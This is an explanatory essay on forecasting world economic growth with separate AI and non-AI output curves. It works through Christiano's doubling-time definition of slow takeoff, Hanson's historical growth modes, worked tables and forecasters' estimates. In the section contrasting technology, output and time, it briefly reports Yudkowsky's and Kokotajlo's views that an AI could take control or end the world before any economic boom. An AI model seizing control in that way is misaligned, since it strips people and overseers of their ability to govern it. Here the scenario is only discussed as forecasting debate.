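# Modelling AI and non-AI output as separate curves in forecasts of world economic growth

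## The claim that slow AI progress could still produce a sudden jump in world output

Forecasts of world economic growth normally plot total output as a single curve. Some forecasters who study artificial intelligence (AI) instead add two curves together. One is the value of what AI systems produce, which is small and grows very fast. The other is the value of everything else, which is huge and grows by a few percent a year. The total stays close to its old path for years and then rises steeply, even though neither curve ever jumps.

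*A “slow takeoff” might still look fast*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, argues that AGI (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do roughly the whole range of human intellectual work) could develop slowly without meeting a common definition of a slow arrival. Under that definition, world output has to double over some four-year period before it ever doubles within a single year. The post divides the economy into a part driven by AI and a part driven by other things, and supposes that the AI part accelerates faster than the rest until it takes over. While the AI part is tiny, even very fast growth in it hardly changes the total. By the time it is big enough to matter, AI is already close to transformative, meaning powerful enough to remake the economy. The result is "slow in terms of technological progress, but it's fast in terms of GDP".

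The argument rests on two sketched graphs. The first shows the scenario above, in which AI starts as the smaller part of the economy and overtakes the rest. The second shows the curve that the four-year definition brings to mind, in which world GDP growth speeds up to an intermediate rate, stays there long enough for GDP to double, and only later reaches the rate at which GDP doubles in a year. The post calls the second graph silly. This is a judgement of plausibility, since the post gives no growth rate for either part of the economy. It appropriately concludes only that it is "a little harder" to draw a believable picture in which AI shows up in GDP well before it becomes superintelligent (far more capable than any human), not that a slow takeoff will definitely look fast.

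Whether the argument works depends on numbers, so the vocabulary of growth comes first.

### Output, growth rates and doubling times

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the market value of all the final goods and services that a country produces in a year. Gross world product (GWP), also called world GDP or world output, is the sum of every country's GDP. Statisticians report both nominal and real output. Nominal output values each year's production at that year's prices, so it rises when prices rise, even if production doesn't. Real output removes price changes using a price index, called a deflator, and is meant to track only quantities. Arguments about takeoff concern real output.

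The International Monetary Fund (IMF), a lending organisation of 191 countries, publishes the standard figures for world output. The April tables in its *Statistical Appendix* (2026) put output at $118.2 trillion in 2025 and project $126.3 trillion for 2026, at market exchange rates. That is a rise of 6.9% in dollars, or 2.6% after removing the effects of price rises and exchange-rate movements. The headline figure for real growth in 2026 is higher, at 3.1%, because it weights countries by purchasing power (what money buys locally), which gives more weight to fast-growing poorer economies. The IMF's October outlook kept the 3.1% forecast for 2026, with growth of 3.5% in 2025 and 3.4% in 2027, according to Xinhua's *IMF edges up 2026 global growth forecast to 3.1 pct* (2026).

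These rates have been steady for a long time, so "a few percent a year" is a fair description of the slow curve. The same IMF tables show average growth of 3.3% a year from 2008 to 2017. Output fell 2.7% in the pandemic year of 2020 and rebounded 6.7% in 2021, but projected growth for 2031 is back at 3.1%.

A growth rate becomes easier to work with as a growth factor, the number by which a quantity multiplies each year. Growth of 3% is a factor of 1.03, and tripling is a factor of 3. A quantity that multiplies by the same factor every year grows exponentially, and it always takes the same time to double, however large it has become. That doubling time is ln 2 divided by the natural logarithm of the factor. The figures that matter here are:

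| Growth per year | Growth factor | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1% (world output, 2026) | 1.031 | about 23 years |
| 19% | 1.19 | 4 years |
| 100% | 2 | 1 year |
| 200% | 3 | about 7½ months |

World output would therefore have to grow about six times as fast as it does now to double in four years. The table also shows why growth in a small AI part goes unnoticed in the total. If AI output were a thousandth of world output and tripled in a year, it would add 0.2% to the total. The IMF's forecast for 2027 changed by that much between April and October 2026.

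On an ordinary graph, any exponential curve looks flat for a long stretch and then seems to shoot upwards, and the place where it seems to bend depends only on how many years the graph covers. World output growing at a constant 3% a year has this shape if the graph is long enough, even though its growth rate never rises. Economists avoid this illusion by using a logarithmic scale, on which equal distances up the axis represent equal multiplications (1, 10, 100, 1,000). Growth at a constant rate then appears as a straight line, which is steeper when the rate is higher. Output growing at 3% a year takes about 78 years to increase tenfold, while output that triples every year takes about two.

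A hockey-stick shape on ordinary axes is not evidence of a sudden change. The LessWrong argument holds only if total output bends upwards on a logarithmic scale, which requires the growth rate of the whole economy to rise.

### How "takeoff" came to mean output

In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom used "takeoff" for the passage from human-level machine intelligence to superintelligence, so a fast takeoff originally meant a fast gain in ability, not in economic output. The dispute over takeoff speed is older than the book. In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson, who expected gradual change, debated Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expected abrupt change. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano later took up the gradualist side. The essay describes him as a gradualist only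 in relative terms, since he still gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three.

Christiano (2018) turned the debate towards output in *Takeoff speeds*, an essay published on 24 February. Christiano thought the two camps mostly agreed about what superintelligence would do once it existed, but disagreed about what the world would look like just before. He argued that a somewhat worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so somewhat worse AI will come first. He also argued that this AI would already transform the world, with growth almost as fast as the best AI would bring. If both claims are right, the economy should be visibly accelerating before superintelligence arrives. In the fast-takeoff view, growth instead goes from 3% a year to 3,000% with no period at 30% in between.

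Given that framing, world output is a natural measure, because if weak AI changes everything, the change ought to appear in what the world produces. The essay defines a slow takeoff as one in which "there will be a complete 4 year interval in which world output doubles", and this comes "before the first 1 year interval in which world output doubles". Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a later written debate about the essay, repeats this definition word for word. Christiano expected the same pattern at other speeds, such as an eight-year doubling before a two-year one.

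The word "complete" means that the four-year period has to end before the one-year period begins. Without that requirement, almost any path would qualify, because output at least doubles over any four-year period that contains a one-year doubling, so long as it does not fall in the other three years. The definition can be called the doubling test. A path of output that passes is a slow takeoff, and one that reaches a one-year doubling without passing is a fast takeoff.

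"Slow" is an odd label for a takeoff that includes four years of 19% growth, which would be unlike anything in the IMF's series. Christiano himself described slow takeoff as AI having a larger effect on the world, sooner. Yudkowsky objected that the large effects might come sooner relative to superintelligence, but that people who expect a slow takeoff usually expect them later in calendar time. The objection seems right, but it doesn't affect the definition, because the doubling test contains no dates.

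### Technology, output and time

People arguing about takeoff conflate three questions that can have different answers: whether AI improves without jumps, whether output rises without jumps, and how long the change takes.

The two sides disagree less about technology than they seem to. Yudkowsky grants that a precursor can nearly always be found. For example, an hour before the first nuclear pile went critical, there was a pile that was almost critical. But he objects that this sort of continuity is easy to find and shows little. Earlier nuclear systems had little net power output, and the Wright brothers' prototypes before the Flyer were not aeroplanes that flew 80% slower.

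The main disagreement is about output. Gradual technological progress produces gradual output growth only if each improvement raises production roughly in proportion, and this can fail in several ways. Yudkowsky points to thresholds and institutions. Designing a vaccine already took only a day, for example, so an AI that did it in an hour would change little while approval took months. Yudkowsky therefore expected growth to stay around 5% a year until an AI capable of ending the world did so, with no economic boom beforehand. Daniel Kokotajlo, who considers GDP overrated as a measure of takeoff, likewise argues that AI could take control before growth accelerates. *Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of “slow takeoff”* makes a milder argument that governments might keep very capable AI out of housing and medicine, so nobody would be much richer.

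In the LessWrong post's scenario, AI output is at first too small to be visible in total world output, and later becomes large enough to show. This requires no threshold, no obstructive regulator and no AI that seizes power. The claim is therefore more interesting than the others in one respect, because a reader who rejects Yudkowsky's whole picture of AI could still accept it. It is also easier to check, since it depends on arithmetic and a few assumptions about the economy.

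Smooth progress can also be fast. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, another Astral Codex Ten essay, compares it to the face of Mount Everest, where every point is only slightly higher or lower than the point a millimetre away, but which nobody would want to ski down. The essay discusses a model by the researcher Tom Davidson, who predicted about three years between AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them. The forecast is continuous, but three years is very short for an economy whose output takes more than twenty years to double.

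In the two-curve argument, a "sudden jump" means that the doubling time of the world economy falls from decades to about a year within a few years. Output itself still grows smoothly, because the sum of two smooth curves is smooth. The doubling test measures how long output spends at intermediate growth rates, so a technology that improved at an even pace throughout can still count as "fast".

### The additive model in one equation

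Write A for AI output in the starting year and R for the remainder, meaning all other output. Let g be the yearly growth factor of AI output and h that of the remainder. World output Y after t years is then

Y(t) = A·gᵗ + R·hᵗ

With g = 3 and h = 1.03, the equation adds a tiny quantity that triples every year to a very large one that grows at 3% a year. Christiano used the same sum, with AI output tripling, in what is evidently his reply under the LessWrong post. The equation is simple because it makes three assumptions.

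Adding the two curves assumes that AI and non-AI output are full substitutes. A dollar of each counts the same, and more of one can make up for any shortage of the other. Under this assumption, a world with ten thousand times as much software but no more food, housing or electricity than today would be enormously richer. If people need the two kinds of output together, the slower-growing kind can limit the total, and the steep rise may come later or not at all. On the other hand, people and AI systems working together may produce more than the two would separately, which would raise output while AI is still a modest part of the economy.

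The exponents use constant values of g and h, although the post describes AI progress as accelerating. AI that speeds up AI research would raise g over time, while a shortage of chips, power or investors would lower it. Growth in the remainder might not stay at 3% either, once AI output is large enough to draw workers and capital away from it.

To use A in the model, a forecaster has to be able to measure AI output, which national accounts don't record separately. When a lawyer drafts a contract with an AI system, the client pays one fee, and the statistics don't divide it between the lawyer and the machine. Korinek and McKelvey's proposed measure, AI GDP, deals with this by treating AI as if it were a separate country that trades with the human economy, but other conventions would give other totals. Investment raises the same difficulty on a larger scale. According to Xinhua, the IMF, in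 its 2026 growth forecast, already credits an AI investment boom with offsetting part of the damage from war in the Middle East. Spending on building a data centre counts towards GDP in the year it happens, and the forecaster has to decide whether it belongs in A or in R before running the model.

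## What happens when a fast-growing and a slow-growing curve are added

If a forecaster has settled the accounting and can estimate AI output, the additive model needs four numbers: the current sizes of AI and non-AI output, and the factor by which each multiplies every year. The forecaster can calculate the rest from these, including how early the change becomes visible and how long it lasts.

### Total growth as a weighted average

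Let s be the AI share at the start of a year, which is A/(A + R). During the year AI output grows to gA and the remainder to hR. Dividing the new total, gA + hR, by the old total, A + R, gives the growth factor of the whole economy:

growth factor of the total = s·g + (1 − s)·h = h + s·(g − h)

Total growth is the average of the two growth rates, weighted by each part's share of output. If AI output triples (g = 3) while non-AI output grows by 3% (h = 1.03), total growth is 3% plus 1.97 percentage points for each percentage point of AI's share. Total growth is then about 5% when AI's share is 1%, and about 23% when it is 10%.

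Since the growth rates g and h stay fixed in this model, total growth can rise only because AI's share of output, s, rises. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* assumes that the AI part accelerates, but total growth would rise without that. Even if AI output only tripled every year, total growth would keep rising as AI became a larger share of the economy.

### The path of the AI share

The ratio of AI output to the remainder, A/R, multiplies by g/h each year. After t years the share is

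s(t) = 1 / (1 + (R/A)·(h/g)ᵗ)

AI's share of total output follows a logistic curve, shaped like a stretched S. While AI output is small, its share grows almost as fast as the ratio of AI to non-AI output. The share rises most steeply when AI and non-AI output are equal, then levels off as it approaches 100%, because by then AI output makes up most of the total it is compared with.

A share of 10% corresponds to a ratio of 1 to 9, and a share of 90% to a ratio of 9 to 1. Moving from the first to the second multiplies the ratio by 81, which takes ln 81 / ln(g/h) years. For g = 3 and h = 1.03, that is 4.39 divided by 1.07, or about 4.1 years. *Investigating international new product diffusion speed* (2012), a study of how quickly consumers take up new products, gives the general formula for any two levels. The 10% and 90% thresholds are only a convention, as Levinson (2026) points out in *The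 ‘b’s’ Knees*, but they are the usual ones in research on the spread of technology. With the same g and h, going from 1% to 99% would take 8.6 years.

Researchers have used this curve for decades to describe one technology displacing another. In *The Dynamics of Energy Systems and the Logistic Substitution Model*, Marchetti, Nakicenovic and colleagues (1978) examined about 300 cases of energy sources competing for a market. For two competitors, their equation is F/(1 − F) = exp(at + b), where F is the newcomer's share. The left side is the ratio of new to old, and the constant a corresponds to ln(g/h). World energy sources took about 100 years to go from 1% to 50% of the market, while AI output that triples every year would make the same rise in share in 4.3 years.

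The energy model of Marchetti and colleagues separates each fuel's share from the growth of total energy production, so oil can take over from coal without the world using energy any faster. An S-shaped share curve is therefore compatible with almost any path for the total. In the additive model, AI output takes nothing away from non-AI output, so all of its growth adds to the total. The acceleration comes from assuming that AI leaves the path of non-AI output unchanged.

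The curve is also exactly logistic only when there are two parts. *On the changeover timescales of technology transitions and induced efficiency changes* (2012) finds that, outside some limiting cases, competition among several technologies produces other shapes. In the energy data, no source exceeded 60% to 70% of the market, because a newer one arrived before it could. If AI output consisted of software services and robots growing at different rates, g would be a weighted average of the two rates and would drift towards the faster one.

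### A worked example

In this example, non-AI output starts at 100 and grows 3% a year, while AI output starts at 0.1 and triples each year. The units are arbitrary. If 100 stood for $100 trillion, AI output would start at $100 billion.

| Year | AI output | Remainder | Total | AI share | Growth during the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 100.0 | 100.1 | 0.1% | – |
| 1 | 0.3 | 103.0 | 103.3 | 0.3% | 3.2% |
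| 2 | 0.9 | 106.1 | 107.0 | 0.8% | 3.6% |
| 3 | 2.7 | 109.3 | 112.0 | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| 4 | 8.1 | 112.6 | 120.7 | 6.7% | 7.8% |
| 5 | 24.3 | 115.9 | 140.2 | 17.3% | 16.2% |
| 6 | 72.9 | 119.4 | 192.3 | 37.9% | 37.1% |
| 7 | 218.7 | 123.0 | 341.7 | 64.0% | 77.7% |
| 8 | 656.1 | 126.7 | 782.8 | 83.8% | 129.1% |

An economist who saw only the growth column would find nothing unusual in the first two years, because growth of 3.2% and then 3.6% is normal for a decent year now. Growth of 4.7% in year 3 would count as a boom, and people would probably look for ordinary causes. AI output has grown 27-fold by then, but it is still less than 2.5% of the total.

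Year 4 is the first clearly anomalous year. World output grows 7.8%, faster than in the 2021 rebound (6.7%), and no earlier slump explains it. Growth then roughly doubles in each of the next three years, to 16%, 37% and 78%. AI output overtakes all other output about halfway through year 7, and the world economy more than doubles in year 8.

However, the growth rate in the table never jumps. It rises by 0.4 percentage points between the first year and the second, then by 1.1, 3.1, 8.5, 21, 41 and 51 points. After year 8 it would keep rising, in smaller steps, towards a ceiling of 200%, the growth rate of AI output. It can never fall, because the AI share never falls. In continuous time, the growth rate increases at a speed proportional to s·(1 − s), which is tiny while either AI or non-AI output is negligible and greatest when the two are equal.

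The acceleration also has no starting date. Growth exceeds 3% by 0.2, 0.6, 1.7, 4.8 and 13.2 percentage points in the first five years, so the excess nearly triples every year. The acceleration appears to begin in the year when this excess becomes larger than the normal fluctuations in the statistics.

### What sets the date and what sets the shape

AI's share of output reaches one half after ln(R/A) / ln(g/h) years, which is 6.5 years in the example. If AI output had started at 0.01 instead of 0.1, reaching one half would have taken 8.6 years. The total growth rate would have followed the same curve about 2.2 years later, because it depends only on AI's share and the two growth factors.

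People can easily disagree tenfold about how much AI produces. If AI output triples every year, a tenfold disagreement shifts the forecast by a little over two years, and a twofold error shifts it by about eight months. The growth factor of AI output affects the forecast far more. In each case in the next table, AI output starts at one thousandth of non-AI output, which grows at 3%.

| AI growth factor g | Ceiling on total growth | Years until AI is half of output | Years for AI share to go from 10% to 90% | Years for total growth to go from 5% to 30% |
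|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 50% | 18.4 | 11.7 | 9.1 |
| 2 | 100% | 10.4 | 6.6 | 4.4 |
| 3 | 200% | 6.5 | 4.1 | 2.6 |
| 10 | 900% | 3.0 | 1.9 | 1.2 |

The last column matters most for the dispute about takeoff, which is largely about whether the world will spend any time at growth rates like 10% or 20%. If AI output grows by half each year, it spends nine years between 5% and 30%, long enough for governments and investors to notice and respond. If AI output grows tenfold each year, that stretch lasts about fourteen months. AI output grows steadily in all four rows, so steady growth in the AI part doesn't settle whether the total will look sudden. (A factor of 3 happens to lie close to the line between passing and failing the doubling test.)

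The growth rate of the remainder hardly affects the shape. With g = 3, the transition would take 4.0 years if the remainder didn't grow and 4.2 years if it grew at 5% a year.

### Why total growth gives little warning

While AI output is small, we can infer only the product s·(g − h) from total growth, where s is the AI share and g − h is the gap between the two growth factors. A small AI share growing very fast can have the same effect on total growth as a larger share growing moderately.

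Suppose a second economy's AI output grows by only 50% a year but starts year 2 with a share of 1.2%, compared with 0.3% in the worked example. Both economies grow 3.6% in that year. In year 3 the worked example grows 4.7% and the second economy 3.8%, a difference that a mild recession or a good harvest could hide. In year 4 they grow 7.8% and 4.2%, and by year 6 they are growing 37% and 5.5%. No analysis of total output up to year 2 could have distinguished between them. A long record of steady 3% growth is similarly weak evidence against an approaching change, because the model predicts such a record before the change.

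If AI and non-AI output were measured separately, two yearly readings of AI output would be enough to tell these economies apart. The readings give g, and tripling is so different from growing by half that each reading could be off by 15% and we could still tell which was happening.

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson (1998) similarly suggested that in earlier economic transitions, the new kind of growth should have existed in small quantities well before it affected the total, and that an observer could have recognised it by its speed. His example is scientific journals, whose number has doubled about every 15 years since around 1750. World output took about a century to double in 1750, but later came to double about every 15 years too.

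But as Hanson also pointed out, many processes grow much faster than the economy for a while, and they almost always slow down once the size of the economy begins to limit them. Very rarely, one keeps its pace and pulls the whole economy up to its own rate. Tracking AI output separately can establish that it is growing quickly now, but extending that growth from a thousandth of the economy to half of it is a further assumption, for which the model provides no evidence.

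### Hanson's sum of growth modes

Hanson's paper is an early attempt to fit summed growth curves to real data. Hanson started with the economist Brad De Long's estimates of world product, which combine modern statistics with much older population figures, and substituted newer population estimates for prehistory. This gave him 54 data points going back to two million BC. He fitted the data with a sum of exponential terms, each with its own starting level and growth rate, and found that four terms matched the data with an average error of 1.8%.

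| Growth mode | Doubling time | Largest term from |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 2,000,000 BC |
| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BC |
| Unnamed | 58 years | 1730 |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 |

This is the additive model with four parts instead of two. Roodman (2020) points out in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* that, taken literally, the model implies the growth processes behind farming and industry were already present among our ape-like ancestors two million years ago. On this reading, they surfaced at different times only because they had different starting levels and growth rates. That is implausible for steam engines but less so for farming, since farming populations do seem to have grown exponentially for several thousand years before they dominated.

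The unnamed mode is a sign of trouble. Hanson could find no natural interpretation for it, and thought it was there mainly because a plain sum would otherwise make the passage from farming to industry too abrupt. So the paper tries a second way of combining the terms, a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) formula:

C = (xᵃ + yᵃ)^(1/a)

When the power a equals 1, this is ordinary addition. A higher power makes the switch from the slow term to the fast one sharper, and a lower power makes it smoother. With this formula, three modes were enough, and the average error fell slightly, to 1.7%. The fitted power was 2.4 for the move from hunting to farming and 0.094 for the move from farming to industry. Hanson interprets this to mean that farming competed with hunting for land and labour, whereas farming and industry helped each other.

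The transition formula from earlier in this section still applies, except that the power a multiplies the speed. Total growth is still a weighted average of the growth of the two terms, and the weight on the new term now takes ln 81 / (a·ln(g/h)) years to go from 10% to 90%. Under Hanson's fitted growth rates, the change to farming took about 2,400 years, while plain addition would have given 5,800. The change to industry took about 430 years, some ten times longer than the 40 years plain addition would have given. Anyone who applies plain addition to AI has to explain why AI should resemble farming more than industry in this respect. The answer depends on how far AI output can replace other output.

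Historical evidence also supports the contrast. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* looked for times when world output doubled without first having doubled over a period four times as long. It found them only before 3000 BC, around the spread of farming, so the industrial revolution was gradual by that standard.

### How far the historical fit can be trusted

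Hanson checked the models by refitting them to data that ended in 1900. The four-term sum predicted that world product would grow 35-fold over the twentieth century, and it grew 37-fold. The CES version predicted only a 22-fold rise. The CES estimate of the industrial doubling time was almost perfect, at 6.4 years against 6.3 with the full data, but its estimate of when industry becomes the larger term was about 2060 instead of 2020. The sum's success is impressive, though the industrial transition was well under way by 1900, so the data already contained the fast curve. A harder test would be to predict the industrial revolution from data ending in 1600.

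The CES version has fit the years since less well. Its parameters imply world growth of nearly 6% a year by 2026, rising toward about 12%, whereas the IMF's figure for 2026 is 3.1%. The comparison is rough, because De Long's series includes an allowance for new kinds of goods that official statistics mostly leave out, but there has been no sign of the predicted rise in growth.

The historical data are also consistent with a model that has no separate parts. Roodman fitted an equation in which the growth rate depends on the size of the economy, so that each doubling of output raises the growth rate by about 46%. In this model, farming and industry are gentle fluctuations along a single accelerating curve. When extrapolated, the curve reaches infinite output, with a median date of 2047. Roodman acknowledges that this is physically impossible and takes it as a hint of instability. The choice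 of model matters to forecasters because they can look for the next growth mode while it is small if growth comes in modes, but there may be no small part to find if the whole economy accelerates with its own size. The data are too weak to decide between the two models, and in *Testing My Growth Model* Hanson concedes that the figures for the foraging and early farming eras are "pretty poor".

Hanson nevertheless extrapolated to a possible next mode. In the CES version, each mode grew more than a hundred times faster than the last, and another step of that size would cut the world economy's doubling time to between 1.3 and 2.3 weeks. *A note on historical economic growth* describes this as a reasonable best guess but states that there is no strong reason for growth modes to follow a regular pattern. Hanson also had only two earlier transitions to extrapolate from, which is very little evidence.

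The calculation is more informative about the shape of the transition than about its speed. Hanson gave the new mode the same smoothing that had stretched the industrial transition over centuries, and assumed that it first became noticeable in 2041. Growth that year would be roughly 3.2% instead of 3%, a 6% increase in the rate. Yet within six years the economy would grow by a larger factor than it had in the previous two million years. By the formula above, this transition takes about three years to go from 10% to 90%, less than in the worked example, even though the power is only 0.094. Smoothing lengthens a transition by a fixed multiple, which a fast enough new curve can offset.

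## The test of a four-year doubling before a one-year doubling

Whether the additive model gives a slow or a fast takeoff depends mainly on g, the yearly growth factor of AI output. The starting sizes of AI and non-AI output only change the date of the takeoff. The takeoff is slow if g is below a threshold close to 3.

### When the first one-year doubling begins

Let x be the ratio of AI output to the remainder at some moment, and measure everything in units of the remainder at that moment. Total output is then x + 1, and a year later it is gx + h. Output doubles over the year if

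gx + h = 2(x + 1)

which rearranges to

x = (2 − h)/(g − 2)

Total growth never falls in this model, so the first one-year doubling begins when the ratio reaches this value. If AI output triples every year and non-AI output grows by 3%, the value is 0.97, so AI output has to be almost as large as non-AI output. If AI output grows tenfold every year, a ratio of 0.12 is enough.

If g is 2 or less, the economy never doubles in a single year. Even when AI output doubles every year, total growth is a weighted average of 100% for AI output and 3% for the rest, so it approaches 100% but never reaches it. This counts as a slow takeoff by default, because the economy completes four-year doublings without a one-year doubling before them.

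### The largest growth factor that passes

To pass, an economy has to complete a four-year doubling before the first one-year doubling begins. Since growth is always rising, the four years with the most growth are the last four before that moment, so those are the only ones to check. At the start of them, AI output was x/g⁴ and the remainder was 1/h⁴. The economy passes if

x + 1 ≥ 2(x/g⁴ + 1/h⁴)

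If the remainder doesn't grow at all (h = 1), then x is 1/(g − 2), and the condition simplifies to

g + 2/g⁴ ≤ 3

If AI output exactly triples each year, the left side is 3.025 and the test narrowly fails, because total output grows by a factor of 1.98 over the four years instead of 2. The largest g that passes is about 2.97. The limit would be exactly 3 if there had been no AI output four years earlier.

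If the remainder grows by 3% a year, the limit rises to about 3.23, because the remainder expands by 12.6% over the four years. With 2% growth the limit is 3.13, and with 5% it is 3.45. The remainder's growth rate barely affects how long the transition takes, but it can determine whether an economy near the limit passes the test.

The next table assumes 3% growth in the remainder.

| AI growth factor g | AI share when the first one-year doubling begins | Growth of total output in the four years before | Takeoff |
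|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | never begins | – | slow |
| 2.5 | 66% | 213% | slow |
| 3 | 49% | 119% | slow |
| 3.23 | 44% | 100% | at the limit |
| 4 | 33% | 67% | fast |
| 10 | 11% | 26% | fast |

In terms of doubling times, a takeoff is slow if AI output takes more than about seven months to double.

The choice of four years affects the limit only slightly. The limit would be 3.09 if the test required a three-year doubling before the first one-year doubling, and 3.33 if it required a five-year doubling. AI output grows so quickly near the limit that an extra year at the start of the period adds little beyond ordinary growth.

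### What a pass looks like

In the worked example, where AI output triples every year, the first four-year doubling ends after 6.25 years and the first one-year doubling begins after 6.43 years, so the economy passes the test by about ten weeks.

This path, from the additive model, has no plateau, unlike the graph that *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* calls silly. The post acknowledges that a believer in slow takeoff need not draw such a graph. In the four years before the one-year doubling begins, total output grows by 17% in the first two years and by 88% in the last two. Growth speeds up throughout, but output still more than doubles over the four years, so the economy passes the test.

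Passing the test therefore guarantees less warning than "a four-year doubling" suggests. Growth would average 8% a year over the first two years, and most of the doubling would come in the last two. A rate of 8% is extraordinary for the world as a whole but familiar from individual countries catching up with richer ones.

Real statistics would also make the result less clear. Christiano's definition allows the intervals to begin on any day, but yearly totals cannot show a ten-week margin. In the worked example, yearly output triples between year 3 and year 7, before it first doubles from one year to the next in year 8, so the economy appears to pass comfortably. If AI output quadrupled every year, the economy would fail the test as defined, but yearly totals would show a pass about two times in three, depending on when the calendar year ended.

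### Christiano's estimate of the boundary

Christiano reached nearly the same boundary without the algebra, in a reply under the LessWrong post. (The reply can be identified as his because its writer recalls giving fast takeoff a 30% chance when proposing the test.) He also adds AI output to human output, and he assumes that AI output triples every year. The first one-year doubling is then the year in which AI output goes from 100% to 300% of human output, which takes the total from two to four times human output. Over the previous four years, AI output grew from almost nothing to 100% of human output. That nearly doubles the total, and growth in human output supplies the rest. Whether a four-year doubling comes first therefore depends roughly on whether AI output grows by more or less than a factor of three each year.

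The algebra supports this. If human output doesn't grow at all, tripling falls just short, but human growth of about 0.4% a year is enough to close the gap. The reply mistakenly calls this the "perfect complements" model, but its sum describes perfect substitutes. Perfect complements are useful only together, like left and right shoes, so adding their quantities would make no sense.

In the reply Christiano also raises his probability of a fast takeoff from 30% to 40–50%. This concedes less to the other side than it seems to, because he says almost all of this probability now lies in worlds close to the boundary. Over the same period his probability for much more abrupt scenarios had fallen below 10%. He could become more confident both that progress would be continuous and that it would count as "fast", because the test splits a continuous range of growth rates at a single point. People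 living in economies with g = 3.1 and g = 3.4 would find it very hard to tell the two apart, yet the test gives them opposite labels.

Christiano's estimates of g are less settled than his estimate of the boundary. In the reply he guesses that the economic output of AGI technology is currently growing by more than a factor of three a year, which would mean a fast takeoff if that rate held. He expects it to slow down, partly because people and AI produce more together than separately and partly because investment can't keep rising at its recent pace. In his 2021 debate with Yudkowsky, he had estimated that AI systems would take about a year to double in impact around the time AI output matches human output. That corresponds to a g of about 2, at which a one-year doubling never happens. He also expected income from AI coding assistants to start below $10 million a year and then double annually.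 His estimates of g therefore lie on both sides of the boundary, and most of the uncertainty about the result comes from g.

### An example in which AI output doubles every year

A commenter under the same post gave a concrete example of slow takeoff. In it, AI is worth $9 billion this year and $18 billion next year, and its value keeps doubling until 2033, when AI raises world GDP from roughly $100 trillion to $200 trillion. The commenter chose doubling over tripling because it seemed to match the criterion that GDP doubles in a year.

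The numbers are inconsistent, because ten doublings turn $9 billion into about $9.2 trillion, and reaching $100 trillion takes more than thirteen. AI output would have to grow by a factor of about 2.54 a year to go from $9 billion to $100 trillion in ten years.

The last step also contains a mistake. If AI output doubles every year, it adds $100 trillion in the year it grows from $100 trillion to $200 trillion. The other $100 trillion of world output hardly grows, so total output rises from $200 trillion to $300 trillion, or 50%. For the whole economy to double in a year, AI output has to more than double to make up for the slower growth of the rest.

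The corrected story is still a slow takeoff, as the commenter concluded, because a factor of 2.54 is below the limit under either assumption about the remainder. The story's first one-year doubling begins when AI output is about 1.8 times the remainder.

### The eight-year test gives a different answer

The formulas above also apply to Christiano's companion test, an eight-year doubling before the first two-year doubling. Over two years, AI output multiplies by g² and the remainder by h², so these replace g and h. If the remainder is static, g² must be below 2.97, so g must be below 1.72. If it grows 3% a year, the limit for g is about 1.90.

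An economy whose AI output grows by a factor between 1.90 and 3.23 each year therefore has a slow takeoff on one test and a fast takeoff on the other. The worked example falls in this range. If its curves are extended backwards, total output grows by only 44% in the eight years before the first two-year doubling begins, far short of the 100% required. Even if AI output exactly doubles each year, in which case total output can never double in one year, the economy narrowly fails the eight-year test, with growth of 86%.

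This happens because an exponential curve has a fixed doubling time. AI output that triples every year grows fast compared with any period much longer than a few months, so its arrival looks more abrupt when the test uses longer periods. With constant growth factors, an economy would pass both tests only if AI output took at least 13 months to double. It could also pass both if growth in AI output sped up over time, starting slowly enough to pass the longer test. Christiano's belief that the pattern would hold at every speed is therefore a stronger claim than his prediction that a four-year doubling would come before a one-year doubling. It fits self-reinforcing growth that accelerates gradually better than it fits the sum of two fixed exponentials.

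### Historical precedents

AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, published its search for historical precedents in April 2020. It found two cases in which world output failed a similar test, doubling over one period before it had completed a doubling over a period four times as long.

The clearer case is the millennium from 4000 to 3000 BC, when output doubled after never having doubled in as little as 4,000 years. The other is the period from 10,000 to 4000 BC, which includes the beginning of agriculture. Output doubled in those 6,000 years, with no sign of an earlier doubling within 24,000 years. Because records that old are sparse, AI Impacts roughly estimated that at the growth rate just before 10,000 BC, output would have taken around 45,000 years to double.

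The period after 1300 AD was also a near miss, because output doubled in the next 300 years but had not doubled in the previous 1,200. It doesn't qualify because output had already doubled over an earlier 1,200-year period, ending in 1200. Part of the growth after 1300 was also recovery from a fall in output between 1100 and 1300.

The prehistoric estimates are not very reliable. AI Impacts found no modern failures of the test, which is better evidence and counts against simply adding the curves. If the whole economy had consisted of the farming and industry curves from Hanson's four-term sum, output would have grown by only about 31% in the 200 years before its first 50-year doubling, and the industrial revolution would have clearly failed the test. The actual transition to industry was more gradual than a sum of two curves would be, as Hanson's unnamed third mode and his smoother formula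 also suggest.

This pattern gives some reason to expect a slow takeoff, though not a strong one. It has two exceptions in twelve thousand years, but the relevant sample is the few times when world growth changed speed, and both exceptions fall around one of them.

### What forecasters expect

The forecasting website Metaculus, which pools its users' predictions, opened a question on the doubling test in March 2018, a month after Christiano's essay appeared. In April 2025, Metaculus' *Will there be a complete 4 year interval in which world output* (2018) gave slow takeoff a 57% chance, based on 221 forecasters. The figure was the same in December 2024 and on 27 October 2025, by which time one more person had made a forecast.

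In *Will there be a 4 year interval in which world output doubles*, Kiely (2020) asked the same site's users whether this would happen before 2050. By October 2025, 92 forecasters together gave it a 43% chance, up from 34% the previous December. The companion question, Metaculus' *Will a 8-year gross world product doubling complete before a 2-year doubling* (2022), stood at 61%, from 45 forecasters.

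The 57% should be no higher than the 43%, because an economy can't complete a four-year doubling before a one-year doubling by 2050 without completing a four-year doubling by 2050. The figures make sense together only if forecasters answered the first question assuming that growth eventually takes off, or if the two groups disagree. In the additive model with constant growth factors, the eight-year test is also harder to pass than the four-year test, yet forecasters give it a slightly higher chance of being passed. They may have accelerating growth in mind, but a four-point gap between groups of different sizes could easily mean nothing.

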